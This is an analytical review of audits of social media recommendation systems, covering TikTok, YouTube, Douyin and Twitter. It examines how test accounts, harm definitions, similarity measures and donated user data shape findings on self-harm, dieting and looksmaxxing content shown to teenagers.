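The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Eight Minutes. That's All It Took* reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. The researchers judged that, by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own policies. Recommendations about suicide and self-harm rose 19-fold. Antipov's (2026) *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* reports that harmful looksmaxxing posts tripled from the first hour to the second. Five of the six accounts were shown at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and according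 to Faisal, three ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such content.

The 19-fold rise is the least informative of these figures. The Center states that it came after the researchers had simulated worsening body anxiety, and the videos the accounts liked included some about suicide and self-harm. By the second hour, the accounts had been running for longer and were also liking different kinds of videos. The rise therefore shows that TikTok's system responds strongly to a 13-year-old's interest in self-harm, but not that it leads a boy who likes workout videos towards self-harm. To test that, the researchers would have needed some accounts that kept liking only workout videos through the second hour.

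A ratio also doesn't show how small the starting number was. In the second hour, one post in four broke the rules, and each account saw a rule-breaking post every 29 seconds. Each account therefore saw a post of any kind about every seven seconds, which comes to about 3,000 posts across the six accounts, about 745 of them rule-breaking. If all the suicide and self-harm posts were among those 745, a 19-fold increase means the first hour had at most 39 (745 / 19) in nearly 4,000 posts, or about 1%.

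"Within eight minutes" is the time for the fastest account, which is always quicker than a typical one. If harmful videos reach each account at random, on average once every 30 minutes, the fastest of six accounts is shown its first one after an average of 30 / 6 = 5 minutes. The median time across the accounts would be a fairer figure.

The accounts also scrolled very quickly. Over the two hours they averaged 6.4 seconds per post, so each saw about 1,130 posts. At the real users' median of about 90 videos a day, seeing that many would take more than 12 days. The fast scrolling most affects the figure of one harmful post every 29 seconds. If the accounts had spent 20 seconds on each post, the same share of one in four would have produced a harmful post every 80 seconds. The early results look worse when counted in posts, because the accounts saw only about 75 posts in eight minutes, fewer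 than the median user watches in a day.

TikTok's spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, said that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app and pointed to the safety features in teen accounts. The company also noted that the experiment used only six accounts. That does limit the precision of the one-in-four figure, because the design effect can easily leave a margin of 10 percentage points on either side. The objection about typical use is weaker. The audit concerns boys who are anxious about their bodies, and what TikTok shows them is hard to judge from most boys' habits. TikTok's rules also prohibit much of this content for everyone, and Pixel Magazine reports that the company says it interrupts repetitive viewing of some looksmaxxing videos. If so, this did not stop three of the six accounts from ending up with feeds full of self-harm content.

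### Declared age

Eltaher and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, compared accounts with declared ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They assessed 3,000 videos by hand, some from passive scrolling and some from searches. Harmful videos appeared more often and sooner on the accounts declared as 13, even though a platform knows the declared age and could show children less of this material. On YouTube, 15% of the videos shown to the younger accounts during passive scrolling were harmful, against about 8% for the older ones.

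An age safeguard should produce the opposite result. However, the 7-point gap on YouTube is much smaller than the range Xue, Corso and colleagues found among ten identical accounts on TikTok, from about 2% to 25%. The YouTube gap is good evidence that the platform did not protect the younger accounts much better, but weaker evidence that it treated them worse.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, ran a much larger audit of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its rival Kwai. They used three accounts with no history and nine that had first liked 10–20 ordinary videos, such as scenes of campus life, and followed 30–50 ordinary creators. After that, the accounts only watched videos. In July, October and December 2025 they collected 168,165 videos, and a classifier flagged 10,268 (6.11%) as potentially harmful to teenagers. Videos met this definition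 if they featured or targeted adolescents and posed a foreseeable risk to their behaviour, mental state or values.

Declared age made no consistent difference to the harmful share, and gender and urban or rural location each changed it by less than a percentage point. The accounts represented users aged 13, 15 and 17, but the researchers registered the youngest as 14 because both platforms verify the identity of anyone under 14. Because the audit compared only younger and older teenagers, it can't show whether the platforms treat minors differently from adults, so it doesn't conflict with Eltaher and colleagues' result.

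The figure of 6.11% describes no actual month. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities carried out a national crackdown on content harmful to minors. Zhou and colleagues followed two accounts through it:

| Account | July | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 14.64% | 2.90% | 3.13% |
| Ordinary likes and follows | 12.92% | 3.14% | 3.90% |

The two feeds were more than twice as bad in July as the overall figure suggests, and about half as bad in October. There were only two accounts and no comparison group unaffected by the crackdown, so something else may have contributed to the change. But both feeds changed by more than 75%, and neither had returned to its July level by December.

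Errors in the labels add more uncertainty. In testing, the classifier caught 92% of harmful videos and wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless ones. In the feeds it must have made fewer false alarms than that, because otherwise they alone would exceed the 2.90% it flagged in October. The lowest rate it recorded on either platform was 2.65%, on Douyin, so the false alarm rate can hardly have been higher. If the error rates were constant, the true share lies between

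(6.11 − 2.65) / (92 − 2.65) = 3.9% and 6.11 / 92 = 6.6%

The lower figure assumes the highest possible false alarm rate and the upper figure assumes none.

Two other results show what did change the feeds. Both apps have a Youth Mode that restricts what they show. With it on, the researchers found no harmful videos among 5,863 on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai. In their survey of 683 Chinese teenagers, though, only 41.5% of those aged 12–13 and 30.6% of those aged 16–17 used it, and most non-users thought it unnecessary. In the second result, a single account opened the comments under more than 50 harmful videos on 6 December without liking or writing anything. Harmful videos rose from about 4% of its feed in October to 32% that day and 51% the next, then fell to 12–13% within a week. One account without a control is weak evidence, but the pattern fits what *The Looks Trap* found about behaviour.

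TikTok does appear to act on declared age for one kind of content, the formal adverts that companies buy from it. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling, meaning what automated analysis of their data suggests about them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of TikTok accounts over ten days. In each pair, one account posed as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interest, gender and location. Of the 7,095 videos collected, 1,346 (19%) were commercial in some way. The accounts posing as minors received few formal adverts, and these did not follow their interests.

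By contrast, videos in which a creator promotes a product for a brand, or a brand advertises on its own account, closely matched the minors' interests. The effect was five to eight times stronger than for formal adverts shown to adults, and it was strongest where nobody had labelled the video as advertising. The DSA does not count any of these videos as adverts, because TikTok is not paid to promote them.

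This does not necessarily mean that TikTok targets children with hidden advertising. An account that lingers on make-up videos will get more of them, and some will be paid promotions even if payment does not affect the ranking. To test whether it does, auditors would have to compare paid and unpaid videos on the same topic. Either way, the child sees the hidden advertising and the gap in the law remains. With only one pair of accounts per interest, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

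### How the definition of harm changes the total

The advertising audit finds compliance under the legal definition of an advert but extensive profiling under a broader one. How an audit defines harm affects its results just as much.

*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,492 short videos shown to 396 test profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Hilbert and colleagues had collected the data in April and May 2023. Each profile represented an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old or a 16-year-old with mental health problems, who was either a girl or a boy and either Black or White, making twelve types in all. The study pooled the videos from all the profiles, so it does not show whether the 16-year-olds with mental health problems got worse feeds than the others.

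Thirty-two coders had judged whether videos were "problematic", meaning unsuitable for children under 13, or "mentally distressing". The average rating for distress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17. But a video entered the distressing category as soon as a single coder marked it. Among the 1,676 videos whose captions the researchers analysed, 833 did so, or 50%. The captioned videos may differ from the rest, so not all of the jump from 17% to 50% comes from the rule. Still, the rule always pushes the total up as coders are added. If each coder independently marks a video with probability p, the chance that at least one of k coders marks it is

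1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.17, this gives 17% for one coder, 43% for three and 61% for five, all for the same videos. Real coders tend to agree on the worst videos, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

The category of distressing videos was also broad. Only 12.5% of them fell under mental health. More than half were in a group the researchers called fear-inducing, which included true crime and a snake breeder hatching pythons. Others showed celebrities or luxury lifestyles. The researchers distinguish explicit harm, such as violence or nudity, from implicit harm in videos presented as entertainment, and from unintended harm, for example when a video meant to raise awareness of anxiety makes an anxious viewer feel worse. The distinction is useful, but a total that combines all three kinds of harm is little help in assessing any one of them.

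The other audits show similar gaps between broad and narrow counts:

| Audit | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| *Deadly by Design* | 595 videos on body image, mental health, eating disorders or self-harm | About 140 on eating disorders or self-harm |
| Xue, Nishimine and colleagues | 50% distressing to at least one coder (captioned videos) | 17% average rating (all videos) |
| *The Looks Trap*, second hour | 70% on body image or looksmaxxing | 25% against TikTok's rules |
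| Zhou and colleagues | 6.11% potentially harmful | 0.23% on self-injury or extreme body modification |

The figure of 140 is an estimate. The four ordinary accounts in *Deadly by Design* received a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds, and the "loseweight" accounts received one every 27 seconds. Over 30 minutes per account, those rates give about 450 videos, which leaves about 140 of the 595 in the categories the researchers called harmful. Even those 140 include recovery stories, because the researchers often could not tell what a video's maker intended. The body image category included every video about weight loss, even those with healthy advice.

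The Chinese audit's broad total mostly reflects a different problem from the one in the Western audits. Sexualised images of minors made up 53.2% of the harmful videos and life-threatening stunts 16.8%. The total also included bizarre but physically harmless challenges, such as straining bubble tea through a sock. The 6.11% for Douyin and Kwai and the 25% for TikTok in *The Looks Trap* therefore measure different things, and they don't show that Douyin and Kwai were four times safer.

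The narrowest definition, which counts only videos that break platform rules, may miss harm that comes from accumulation, because the rules apply to one video at a time. Suppose one feed of 200 videos has 12 that break the rules on self-harm and nothing else of concern, while another feed of 200 has no violations but 140 cheerful, lawful videos about losing weight. The violation rate is 6% for the first feed and 0% for the second, but the second may be worse for a girl with anorexia, and stricter removal of prohibited videos would not change it. An audit of accumulation therefore has to count lawful videos too, and should publish that count separately from the count of violations, as *The Looks Trap* does with its 70% and 25%. However, these audits measured only exposure, so it is an assumption that 140 dieting videos might do more damage than 12 about self-harm.

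### From test accounts to real children

There is strong evidence that an account registered as a child's can quickly reach a feed full of self-harm, dieting or misogynistic videos. A few accounts are enough to show that this can happen, and several independent groups have now observed it in several countries, with both automated and manual scrolling. The results from 2026 are no better than those from 2022. The weaknesses in the individual figures do not affect this claim, because even the slower accounts reached such a feed within hours.

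How many children have such feeds is a separate question, and it depends on two things:

share of children with such a feed = Σ P(behaviour) × P(such a feed | behaviour)

The sum runs over all the ways in which children use the app. Test accounts provide an estimate of the second probability for only the one or two kinds of behaviour the auditor chose. In *The Looks Trap*, three of six accounts ended in a self-harm rabbit hole, which suggests a probability of one half, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 88%. If 1% of 13-year-old boys behaved as these accounts did, about 0.5% of boys would get such a feed by this route. If 10% did, the figure would be 5%. The audit didn't measure how many boys behave this way, so that number has to come from studies of real users' histories. TikTok usually replies that real teenagers behave differently, which is a fair point about the first probability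 but doesn't affect the second.

Average figures can also hide what the most vulnerable children are shown, because a feed can put harmful or distressing videos first for one user even though they are evidently not very popular overall. In the Chinese audit, harmful videos received half as many likes as harmless ones on Douyin and 89% as many on Kwai. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues likewise found that distressing videos had fewer views and likes than others.

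Surveys and interviews give some idea of what real teenagers see. More than two-thirds of the Chinese teenagers in Zhou and colleagues' survey said they had seen at least one of the nine kinds of harmful content, though their answers don't show whether it came from the feed, a search or a friend. Kids and Youth reports that in Britain, the Centre for Young Lives combined alias accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy with group discussions among 33 boys and young men. Discussions like these can show how boys come across looksmaxxing and what they think of it, but 33 participants are too few to estimate how common it is.

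There is even less evidence of actual harm. About a third of the Chinese teenagers said harmful videos strongly affected their emotions and values, and the rest reported little effect. Zhou and colleagues also found that 3.5% of comments under videos of self-injury and extreme body modification expressed a wish to copy them. The example they quote is from someone who wanted facial piercings.

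## Why audits of the same feed reach different results

In 2021, two audits of TikTok reached different conclusions about what most influences its feed. The Wall Street Journal's investigation identified the time an account spends on each video as the main factor. Boeker and Urman found that following a creator had the strongest effect and wrote that they could not confirm the newspaper's result. They were less sure how the weaker factors ranked, placing liking above watching in their abstract but marginally below it in their concluding section. The answer matters for vulnerable users because they can withdraw a like or unfollow a creator, but they can't undo the time they spent watching a video.

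When two audits disagree, the platform may have changed between them, the supply of videos may have changed, or the auditors may have measured different things. Repeating an old audit is the obvious way to find out which, but this has proved difficult.

### Repeating a TikTok audit after three and a half years

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues reran experiments from Boeker and Urman and from *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), which had reached similar conclusions about likes, follows and watch time. In each experiment, a control account only watched videos, while its partner connected from another country, watched some videos for longer, liked some, or followed some creators. Each account went through four sessions about a day apart, so that TikTok had time to adjust its recommendations.

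The work took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months over five months, partly because of problems with the earlier audits. Boeker and Urman had published their code without a description of its database, so Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct one from the program. The link to the other audit's code did not work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video in some scenarios, and in places the code contradicted the text.

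TikTok had changed too. About one item in 20 was now a livestream, and the structure of the web page differed between countries. The researchers had to choose new interests for their accounts because the 2021 accounts had looked for videos about that summer's European football championship. Mosnar and colleagues suspect that TikTok banned 20 of their accounts because of the proxy servers they used, some of which were not in the country the provider had stated.

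Two audits of TikTok used different scales to measure how similar the feeds of identical accounts were. In 2021, Boeker and Urman counted the posts that appeared in both feeds and found an overlap of about 35%. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues paired every video in one feed with every video in the other, calculated the share of hashtags that each pair had in common, and took the average. They measured a similarity of about 10% and concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse. But most feeds cover many subjects, and the videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to each other, so even two copies of that feed would score only about 20% on this scale. The fall from 35% to 10% is therefore weak evidence that the feeds had become more varied.

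The change in the strongest signal is also less certain than it looks. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching now had more influence than following. They compared the feeds of each pair of accounts at the start and end, using a loose measure of hashtag similarity. When one account watched some videos for longer, similarity fell by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, as expected if TikTok was adapting that account's feed. But similarity rose by 1.5 points when one account followed creators, and by 9 points when it liked random videos.

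Most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing from TikTok's records. If TikTok never registered them, something other than liking caused the 9-point rise, so changes of one or two points are too small to rank the signals. There is better evidence that watching matters, since accounts that played videos of interest four times received a clearly growing share of such videos. It is still unclear whether watching has come to matter more than following. If the website passed on follows in 2021 but not in 2025, that alone could explain the apparent change.

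### Two measures of the same feeds

Mosnar and colleagues used two measures of similarity in their test of location. The strict one is the Jaccard similarity of two videos' hashtags. The loose one counts two videos as similar if a hashtag on one matches all or part of a hashtag on the other. The researchers allowed partial matches so that "cat" would match "cutecat", but "cat" also matches "vacation". A video tagged "cat", "funny" and "home" and another tagged "vacation", "beach" and "sunset" therefore score 0% on the strict measure and 100% on the loose one.

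| Measure | Control accounts, all in the United States | Accounts in different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (share of hashtags in common) | 25–38% | Roughly a tenth of that |
| Loose (any match, including part of a hashtag) | 80–90% | About 65% |

An auditor using only the strict measure would report that location changes almost the whole feed, while one using only the loose measure would report a moderate effect from the same videos. The strict measure overstates the effect because it partly reflects language. A German video tagged "Katze" and an English one tagged "cat" count as having nothing in common. The loose measure can understate the effect, because if most pairs of videos match anyway, there is little room for a difference to appear. Both measures show that location has an effect, but they differ on its size.

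The choice of measures can also change which signal appears to affect a feed most. Auditors expect a feed to contain less popular videos as it becomes more personal, because fewer people share a narrow interest. Among accounts that liked random videos or followed random creators, the average number of views per video fell by 67% between the first 125 videos and the last 125, compared with 18% for their controls. Among accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. Likes and follows therefore had a strong effect on popularity, while longer watching had none in the expected direction. Yet watching had the largest effect when the measure was hashtags. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results could support either conclusion, so auditors should choose and publish their measure beforehand.

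### Starting videos, topics and shortcuts

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) varied the audit method and kept everything else as constant as they could. They did this partly because two earlier YouTube audits, by Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) and Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), disagreed about whether the recommendations lean left or right. The two teams had maintained their accounts differently, watched different fractions of each video and started from different videos.

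Chandio and colleagues gave each test account a history of 32 videos. These were either fringe videos, for example from forums for climate sceptics and flat-earthers, or popular videos on the same topics. The account then opened a starting video on an unrelated topic, which was also either obscure or popular, and followed YouTube's recommendations ten steps deep. Accounts with different settings moved in step, within seconds of each other. The researchers then measured how much further apart the recommendations were under different settings than under identical ones. These are the results for the average number of views of the recommended videos:

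| What changed | Effect, in millions of views | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting video, after a popular history | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Starting video, after a fringe history | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| History, before a popular starting video | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| History, before an obscure starting video | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Clearing the history | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| First step or tenth step | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |
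| Browser cookies instead of a logged-in account | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Loading a link instead of clicking on it | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Watching 50% of each video instead of 100% | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 25% instead of 50% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 10% instead of 25% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |

A single starting video influenced the recommendations more than the 32 videos watched before it. If an auditor builds a watch history like a depressed teenager's and then starts from a pop song, the recommendations may mostly reflect the pop song. How far the audit followed the recommendations mattered even more. By the tenth step, the recommended videos had less than half as many views as at the first step and came from a narrower range of channels.

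Several shortcuts did not measurably change the results. Auditors could identify test accounts by browser cookies instead of paying for real accounts (Chandio and colleagues paid $8 a month for each). They could also load links directly and watch only part of each video. The intervals for cookies and direct links are narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as that of the starting video, but the intervals for watching less than half of a video are too wide to do so. With only four sets of recommendations per setting, an effect of 3.5 million views remains possible when the accounts watch 25% instead of 50%. The result for partial viewing also doesn't carry over to TikTok, because a tenth of an hour-long YouTube video is six minutes, while a tenth of a 30-second clip is three seconds, which looks like a skip.

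The choice of topic can matter as much as the starting video. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, gave 32 accounts an interest in one of four topics. Each account first searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. For the next 15 days it used the main feed for about an hour a day and did the same with every video that matched its views on the topic, or that was about cooking. The eight accounts for each topic received very different numbers of videos about it:

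| Topic | Videos about the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok kept recommending political videos for as long as the user showed interest in them, but it dropped climate change and offered recipes instead, so auditors who tested only one of these topics would reach different conclusions about the feed. Supply doesn't fully explain the difference between topics, because the most common hashtags for politics and vaccination were about equally popular. Earlier audits of YouTube and TikTok have also disagreed about whether feeds lead people to extreme videos or back to mainstream ones, and differences in topic may explain some of these conflicts. Auditors therefore can't assume that a result for dieting videos also applies to self-harm videos.

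### Auditing a recommender whose rule is known

On a real platform, outsiders cannot check which of two conflicting audits is right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, got round this by building their own recommender. Volunteers had installed a browser add-on that recorded 16.7 million appearances of posts in their Twitter timelines, together with their likes and retweets. The researchers trained a model on these records and used it to compose feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days. The ranking rule was

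score = P(like) + P(retweet)

They also gave each account a chronological feed. Because they knew the rule and could see every feed, they could compare the result for realistic users with what an audit with typical settings would have found.

Audit results can be distorted when test accounts follow too few others or when sessions are too short. The test accounts in one earlier Twitter audit followed fewer than 60 others, whereas three-quarters of users follow more than 150. In the simulation, the typical post in the ranked feed was 3.7 hours older than in the chronological feed when accounts followed realistic numbers of others, but only 2.0 hours older when they followed 10 to 100. The audit would therefore have missed nearly half of this effect. These figures and the paper's discussion contradict one sentence in the paper, which has the effect exaggerated when accounts follow few others.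 Short sessions did exaggerate the ranking's effect, which was to reduce the variety of authors by 30% in sessions of realistic length but by 40% in the first ten posts. Because the two errors run in opposite directions, an audit with both might come close to the truth by luck.

Averaging over all users caused a more serious error, because it made the system appear to favour the right. The ranking rule does not refer to politics, but across the whole population it increased the appearances of posts by far-right members of parliament by 70%, and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split the users by political leaning, most groups saw more of the politicians they agreed with. Far-left users, for instance, saw 42% more posts by communist members and 31% fewer by members of the centrist governing party.

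An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 users lean right and 40 lean left, and a chronological feed shows each of them ten posts from each side. A ranked feed instead shows each user 15 posts from their own side and seven from the other.

- Right-wing posts go from 1,000 to 60 × 15 + 40 × 7 = 1,180, a rise of 18%.
- Left-wing posts go from 1,000 to 40 × 15 + 60 × 7 = 1,020, a rise of 2%.

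The system treats both sides identically, and the gap comes entirely from the mix of users. But splitting users by political leaning doesn't always remove such a gap. When Morosini and colleagues did this on X in 2024, the ranked feed showed both groups more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, while left-leaning posts became rarer for right-leaning accounts. Splitting users is useful because a real asymmetry of this kind would remain after the split.

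In the simulation, far-left users also saw up to twice as many posts from some far-right politicians, apparently because both were hostile to elites, so left-right position did not explain every result. The results also depended on how exposure was counted. With ranking, 10% fewer far-left users saw any post from the far-left party La France insoumise, but the party's posts appeared in far-left users' feeds 34% more often in total. An audit of self-harm content could likewise find fewer accounts seeing more of it, so it should report both how many accounts saw any and how much those accounts saw.

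Each simulated feed was independent of the one before, so the recommender never learned from users' behavior, and the simulation cannot test audits of rabbit holes. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulates a simpler system that does learn, by recommending what similar users have consumed. When test users who had started with a far-right video picked recommendations at random, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead chose according to their own preferences, they consumed no more extreme content than they would have picked from the full catalogue, and on average less. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same recommender by changing only how the test accounts choose. The model had 600 users and one set of parameters, so it shows that such a reversal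 is possible but not how common it is.

### What would make audits comparable

Other auditors need the code, the exact settings and the items that the accounts received. Mosnar and colleagues point out that without the items, nobody can recalculate the original result with a new measure, or tell whether the ranking system has changed or only the supply of videos. Links are not enough, because posts disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that some posts were unavailable months after collection because of deletions, moderation or changed privacy settings.

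Sharing data so that others can recount it conflicts with the privacy of the people in the videos. Chandio and colleagues published only links, so a creator who withdraws a video also removes it from the data. That protects the creator but prevents an exact recount. Pecher and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise by publishing their analysis code and giving researchers the anonymised data and labels on request.

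Some technical obstacles are getting smaller. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) audited TikTok through its phone app, which avoids the website's problem of losing likes. Its researchers also cloned accounts, so several copies began with the same history and any differences that followed had to come from later actions or from noise. TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran on the website, although the same institute had lost 20 a few months earlier.

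Auditors can distinguish a lasting change from a passing one only by repeating the audit. Pecher and colleagues found that accounts interested in both sides of US politics received mostly videos opposed to the right in January 2026, whereas some audits around the 2024 election had found a tilt towards the right. They suspect that the news at the time contributed, and say that an audit would have to run for months to find out. Running the audit on several platforms would also help show the cause. If videos about extreme diets become more common on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in the same week, the likely cause is a trend among creators, whereas an increase only on TikTok makes a change to its ranking system more plausible. Within one platform, auditors can make a similar comparison with a neutral topic such as cooking.

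The annual audits that the DSA requires don't fill this gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes how the professional firms that carry them out use techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, to check that a control works at the time of the visit. An accounting control normally keeps working until someone deliberately changes it, but a recommender keeps changing in response to new posts and user behaviour, even if nobody touches the code.

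Continuous monitoring is expensive, though, and repeating an audit with too few accounts may be useless. In the earlier example with an exposure share of 25%, six accounts gave a margin of about 10 points. Two audits of that size could only detect a change of about 13 points or more, so a real improvement from 25% to 15% could be mistaken for noise. With 30 accounts in each audit, a change of about 5 points would be enough. An auditor with a limited budget should probably run one narrow test on many accounts every few months, using new accounts each time so that the effects of account history aren't confused with changes to the platform. Much of the nine person-months went into reconstructing other people's work, and auditors who maintain and publish their own code would not have to repeat that effort every time.

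A single audit can still prove that a safeguard failed on a particular day. If an account with a declared age of 13 receives a self-harm video that the platform prohibits, and the auditor has saved the video and the account's settings, the proof requires no control account or noise level. A clean feed later does not refute it, just as the clean feeds on Douyin in October 2025 did not make July's figures wrong. Mosnar and colleagues argue that regulators cannot use findings nobody can reproduce to demand changes and then verify them. This is true of verification but too strong for demands, because a regulator can require a company to explain a documented failure without knowing how often it happens. To check the repair, the regulator needs a second audit with the same method, so the first audit must be repeatable.

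## Audits based on data donated by users

Test accounts can't show how many real users behave as the accounts do, or what someone with an illness receives over months of ordinary use. To find out, researchers ask users to donate their platform records. Asking people what they remember is far less precise. In *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) compared survey answers with TikTok's records for the same month. Of two people who said they used the app "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and the other 19,526.

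### From a data request to a donated file

European and British data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Australian privacy law contains a similar right. TikTok users can request their copy in the app's settings. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, donors waited 2 to 14 days for the file. Donors then open the file in the researchers' software, which ideally runs on their own device and removes private material before any data leaves the device. They check the remaining data, consent to sharing it and upload it.

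Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues built such a system for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). The system automatically removed profile details, private messages, internet addresses and purchases. Donors had to share their viewing history, for $5, and could add their searches, likes, comments and other records for a dollar or two each.

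The viewing history lists the web address and start time of each video watched. It doesn't show what the videos are about, so researchers have to fetch each video's page with a script. They can't do this for videos that have since been deleted or made private. Zannettou and colleagues could not retrieve 17% of the 4.9 million different videos in their files. Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll*, a British report on children's use of TikTok, covers seven children who donated their histories for January 2026. When the researchers tried to fetch the videos in April and May, between 13% and 33% of each child's videos were unavailable, 22% on average.

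These gaps matter for audits of harmful content because platforms delete videos that break their rules. Suppose 22% of the videos in a history are missing and 2% of the retrievable ones are harmful. The true share of harmful videos is 1.6% if none of the missing videos are harmful, and 3.8% if they are harmful five times as often as the retrievable ones.

Other records have gaps too. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), discussed below, found that TikTok supplied only the last 180 days of viewing. Zannettou and colleagues' files all lacked two months of likes, probably because of a logging fault at TikTok. The viewing history seems more reliable, since it matched the activity of Mosnar and colleagues' test accounts almost exactly. But it doesn't show why TikTok chose a video, or whether the user reached it through the feed, a search or a friend's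 link.

The file also doesn't include how long anyone watched. Researchers estimate this from the gap between one start time and the next, as in this invented example:

| Video | Length | Start time | Gap before the next video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | 20 s | 20:00:00 | 4 s |
| Fasting diary | 30 s | 20:00:04 | 30 s |
| Football clip | 15 s | 20:00:34 | 24 min 26 s |
| Dog video | 12 s | 20:25:00 | … |

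This user skipped the recipe, watched the diary to the end and probably put the phone down during the football clip. Zannettou and colleagues treat any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break, so they would not count the 24 minutes as viewing. Revealing Reality would count them, because it excludes only gaps of more than an hour. But the stricter rule also discards a genuine viewing of a three-minute video. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) uses the same kind of gap to calculate what percentage of each video a donor watched.

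### Browser extensions and screen recordings

A browser extension can record a feed as the website displays it, including the order of the posts and those the user scrolls past. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's Twitter data came from one. An extension can't record what people see in the phone app, where most of them use social media, or anything from before the user installed it. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), Clément Henin, a researcher on explaining algorithms, objects that only people keen on auditing will install one. He recommends anonymised download files from a representative sample of users instead.

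Phone screen recordings capture what the app shows, including captions, advertising labels and videos that later disappear. Revealing Reality asked 23 children aged 14 to 16 for recordings of three to five minutes. In one minute of scrolling, a 15-year-old saw five adverts and a post whose creator earned commission on sales. The children chose when to record and could review the recordings before sending them. Revealing Reality has found that children who know they are recording sometimes skip videos they would otherwise watch. It considers the effect modest, but the effect may be larger for a child who is ashamed of watching videos about self-harm.

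Short clips also often miss rare content. If 1% of the videos a child is shown promote eating disorders, about two-thirds of clips containing 40 videos would include none of them (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

Automatic screenshots cover longer periods. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* (Yap, Skeggs et al., 2025) describes a Stanford project whose software captures a volunteer's screen every five seconds while the phone is in use. At that rate, the software has only a 40% chance of capturing a video that stays on the screen for two seconds, but it will capture any private message that the volunteer reads for ten seconds.

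### How real users watch

Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million video views from 347 people between July 2020 and February 2022. The median donor watched about 90 videos a day, in 27 minutes. Among views where the video's length was known, donors watched 45% to the end and skipped 24% before a fifth of the video had played. Only about 10% of views came from accounts the donors already followed. This share stayed stable as donors followed more accounts, which fits Meßmer and Degeling's point about unfollowing.

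The seven children in Revealing Reality's donation study watched far more, averaging 708 videos a day, with a range of 359 to 1,021. They watched around half or more of these for five seconds or less. This weakens the objection that the accounts in *The Looks Trap* scrolled too fast, because the average child in this group saw as many posts in little more than a day and a half as each of those accounts did in the whole audit. At least some teenagers therefore scroll as fast as the test accounts did, though seven volunteers can't establish what is typical.

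Some of the children's accounts were also registered with adult ages, unlike test accounts that declare a child's age. Two 15-year-olds had accounts with registered ages of 32 and 20, and a 14-year-old's account gave an age of 36. All three received adverts for gambling or alcohol brands, which TikTok's rules forbid advertisers to show to children. An audit that uses only accounts with a declared age of 13 can find that a safeguard works, but it can't show whether children registered as adults are protected.

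Donated histories can also help estimate how personalized a feed is. Vombatkere and colleagues traced roughly 30–50% of TikTok videos to users' interests and earlier interactions. The rest may include popular videos, TikTok's attempts to find new interests and responses to signals missing from the files. A video that matches a user's history was not necessarily recommended because of it. Someone who has liked football clips would probably receive some during a World Cup even if TikTok had ignored the likes.

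### Why people with eating disorders receive different feeds

Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Melbourne compared donated TikTok data from people with eating disorders and from healthy controls. The comparison covered more than a million videos, according to the team's later review (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*). The users with eating disorders received a disproportionate number of videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and of videos that promote eating disorders. They were much more likely than the controls to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for example by liking them. The two groups used TikTok about the same amount overall.

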